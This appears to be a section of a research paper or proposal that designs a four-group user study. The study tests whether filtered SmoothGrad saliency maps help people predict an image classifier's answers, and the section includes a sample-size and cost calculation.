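A direct test could use the procedure of Colin and colleagues with four randomly assigned groups. During training, everyone sees the same pictures and the network's answers, along with one of the following:

- no map
- the raw SmoothGrad map
- the SmoothGrad map with a filtered gradient, at a cut-off chosen beforehand by maximising F
- an equally smooth map from a copy of the network with random weights.

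SmoothGrad is a sensible choice because it had the largest gain in F on ResNet50. If filtering doesn't help people understand the model in that case, it is unlikely to help much where the gains were smaller.

The maps in the last two groups should differ only in which parts of the image they highlight. Using the same cut-off helps, but the researchers should also match the colour scale and the size of the highlighted area. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) matched the area in its user study by adding each competing map's highest-scoring pixels until the areas were equal.

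Participants then predict the network's answers for new pictures without maps. Anyone who knows the animals can predict the network's correct answers, so it should be wrong on half of these pictures, and the researchers should report participants' accuracy on that half separately. A confidence rating after each prediction would show whether filtering makes people more confident in their wrong predictions. At the end, participants describe the rule in their own words.

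It would help to know in advance which rule the model uses. Sarpong and Commey describe a method for text in which researchers plant a known shortcut in the training data, then check that the model uses it. The same method could work for images, with a broad cue such as background colour in one task and a mark a few pixels wide in another. Filtering might help with the first task and hurt with the second, and averaging the results from both would hide this difference.

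If people do better with the filtered map than with the raw one, but just as well with the random network's map, then filtering has made the pictures less distracting without giving people more information about the model. If they do better with the filtered map than with either of the others, the benefit must come from something the trained network has learned. If they do better with the filtered map than with the raw one, but no better than with no map, the improvement has no practical value.

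### How many people it would take

The outcome is each person's share of correct predictions. To detect a difference d between two groups when scores have standard deviation s, each group needs about

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²·s² / d²

people. Here z₁ depends on how strict the significance test is, and z₂ on the chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The study has two main comparisons, filtered against raw and filtered against random. Testing each at 2.5% instead of 5% keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% or below, and gives z₁ = 2.24. For an 80% chance of detection, z₂ = 0.84.

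Suppose that we want to detect a difference of 5 percentage points, and that s is 15 points, close to the spread in the husky task. Then

n = 2 × (2.24 + 0.84)² × 0.15² / 0.05² ≈ 172.

With four groups, that makes 688 people for one task. The spread makes a large difference, and in the group with perfect highlights Baer and colleagues found one of about 24 points:

| Difference to detect | People per group, s = 15 points | People per group, s = 24 points |
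|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 172 | 438 |
| 8 points | 67 | 172 |
| 10 points | 43 | 110 |

A small pilot would show which column is closer. It would also show whether the task is so easy or so hard without a map that a map could help only a little.

Colin and colleagues had about 30 people per group in the husky task. This gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of around 10 points between two methods, and correcting for multiple comparisons would have lowered that chance. They would probably have missed an effect half that size.

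Running one task with a broad cue and one with a small cue would take 1,376 people, assuming the smaller spread. Screening removed more than a third of participants in the earlier study, so the researchers might need to recruit about 2,200. Paying them $1.40 each, as Colin and colleagues did, would cost roughly $3,000 before platform fees. Longer sessions or fairer pay would cost more.

The number of pictures matters too, because if everyone sees the same 21 test pictures, adding participants gives a more precise answer about those 21 but little more information about other pictures. Drawing each person's set at random from a few hundred pictures, and accounting for differences between pictures in the analysis, would fix this with almost no extra effort.
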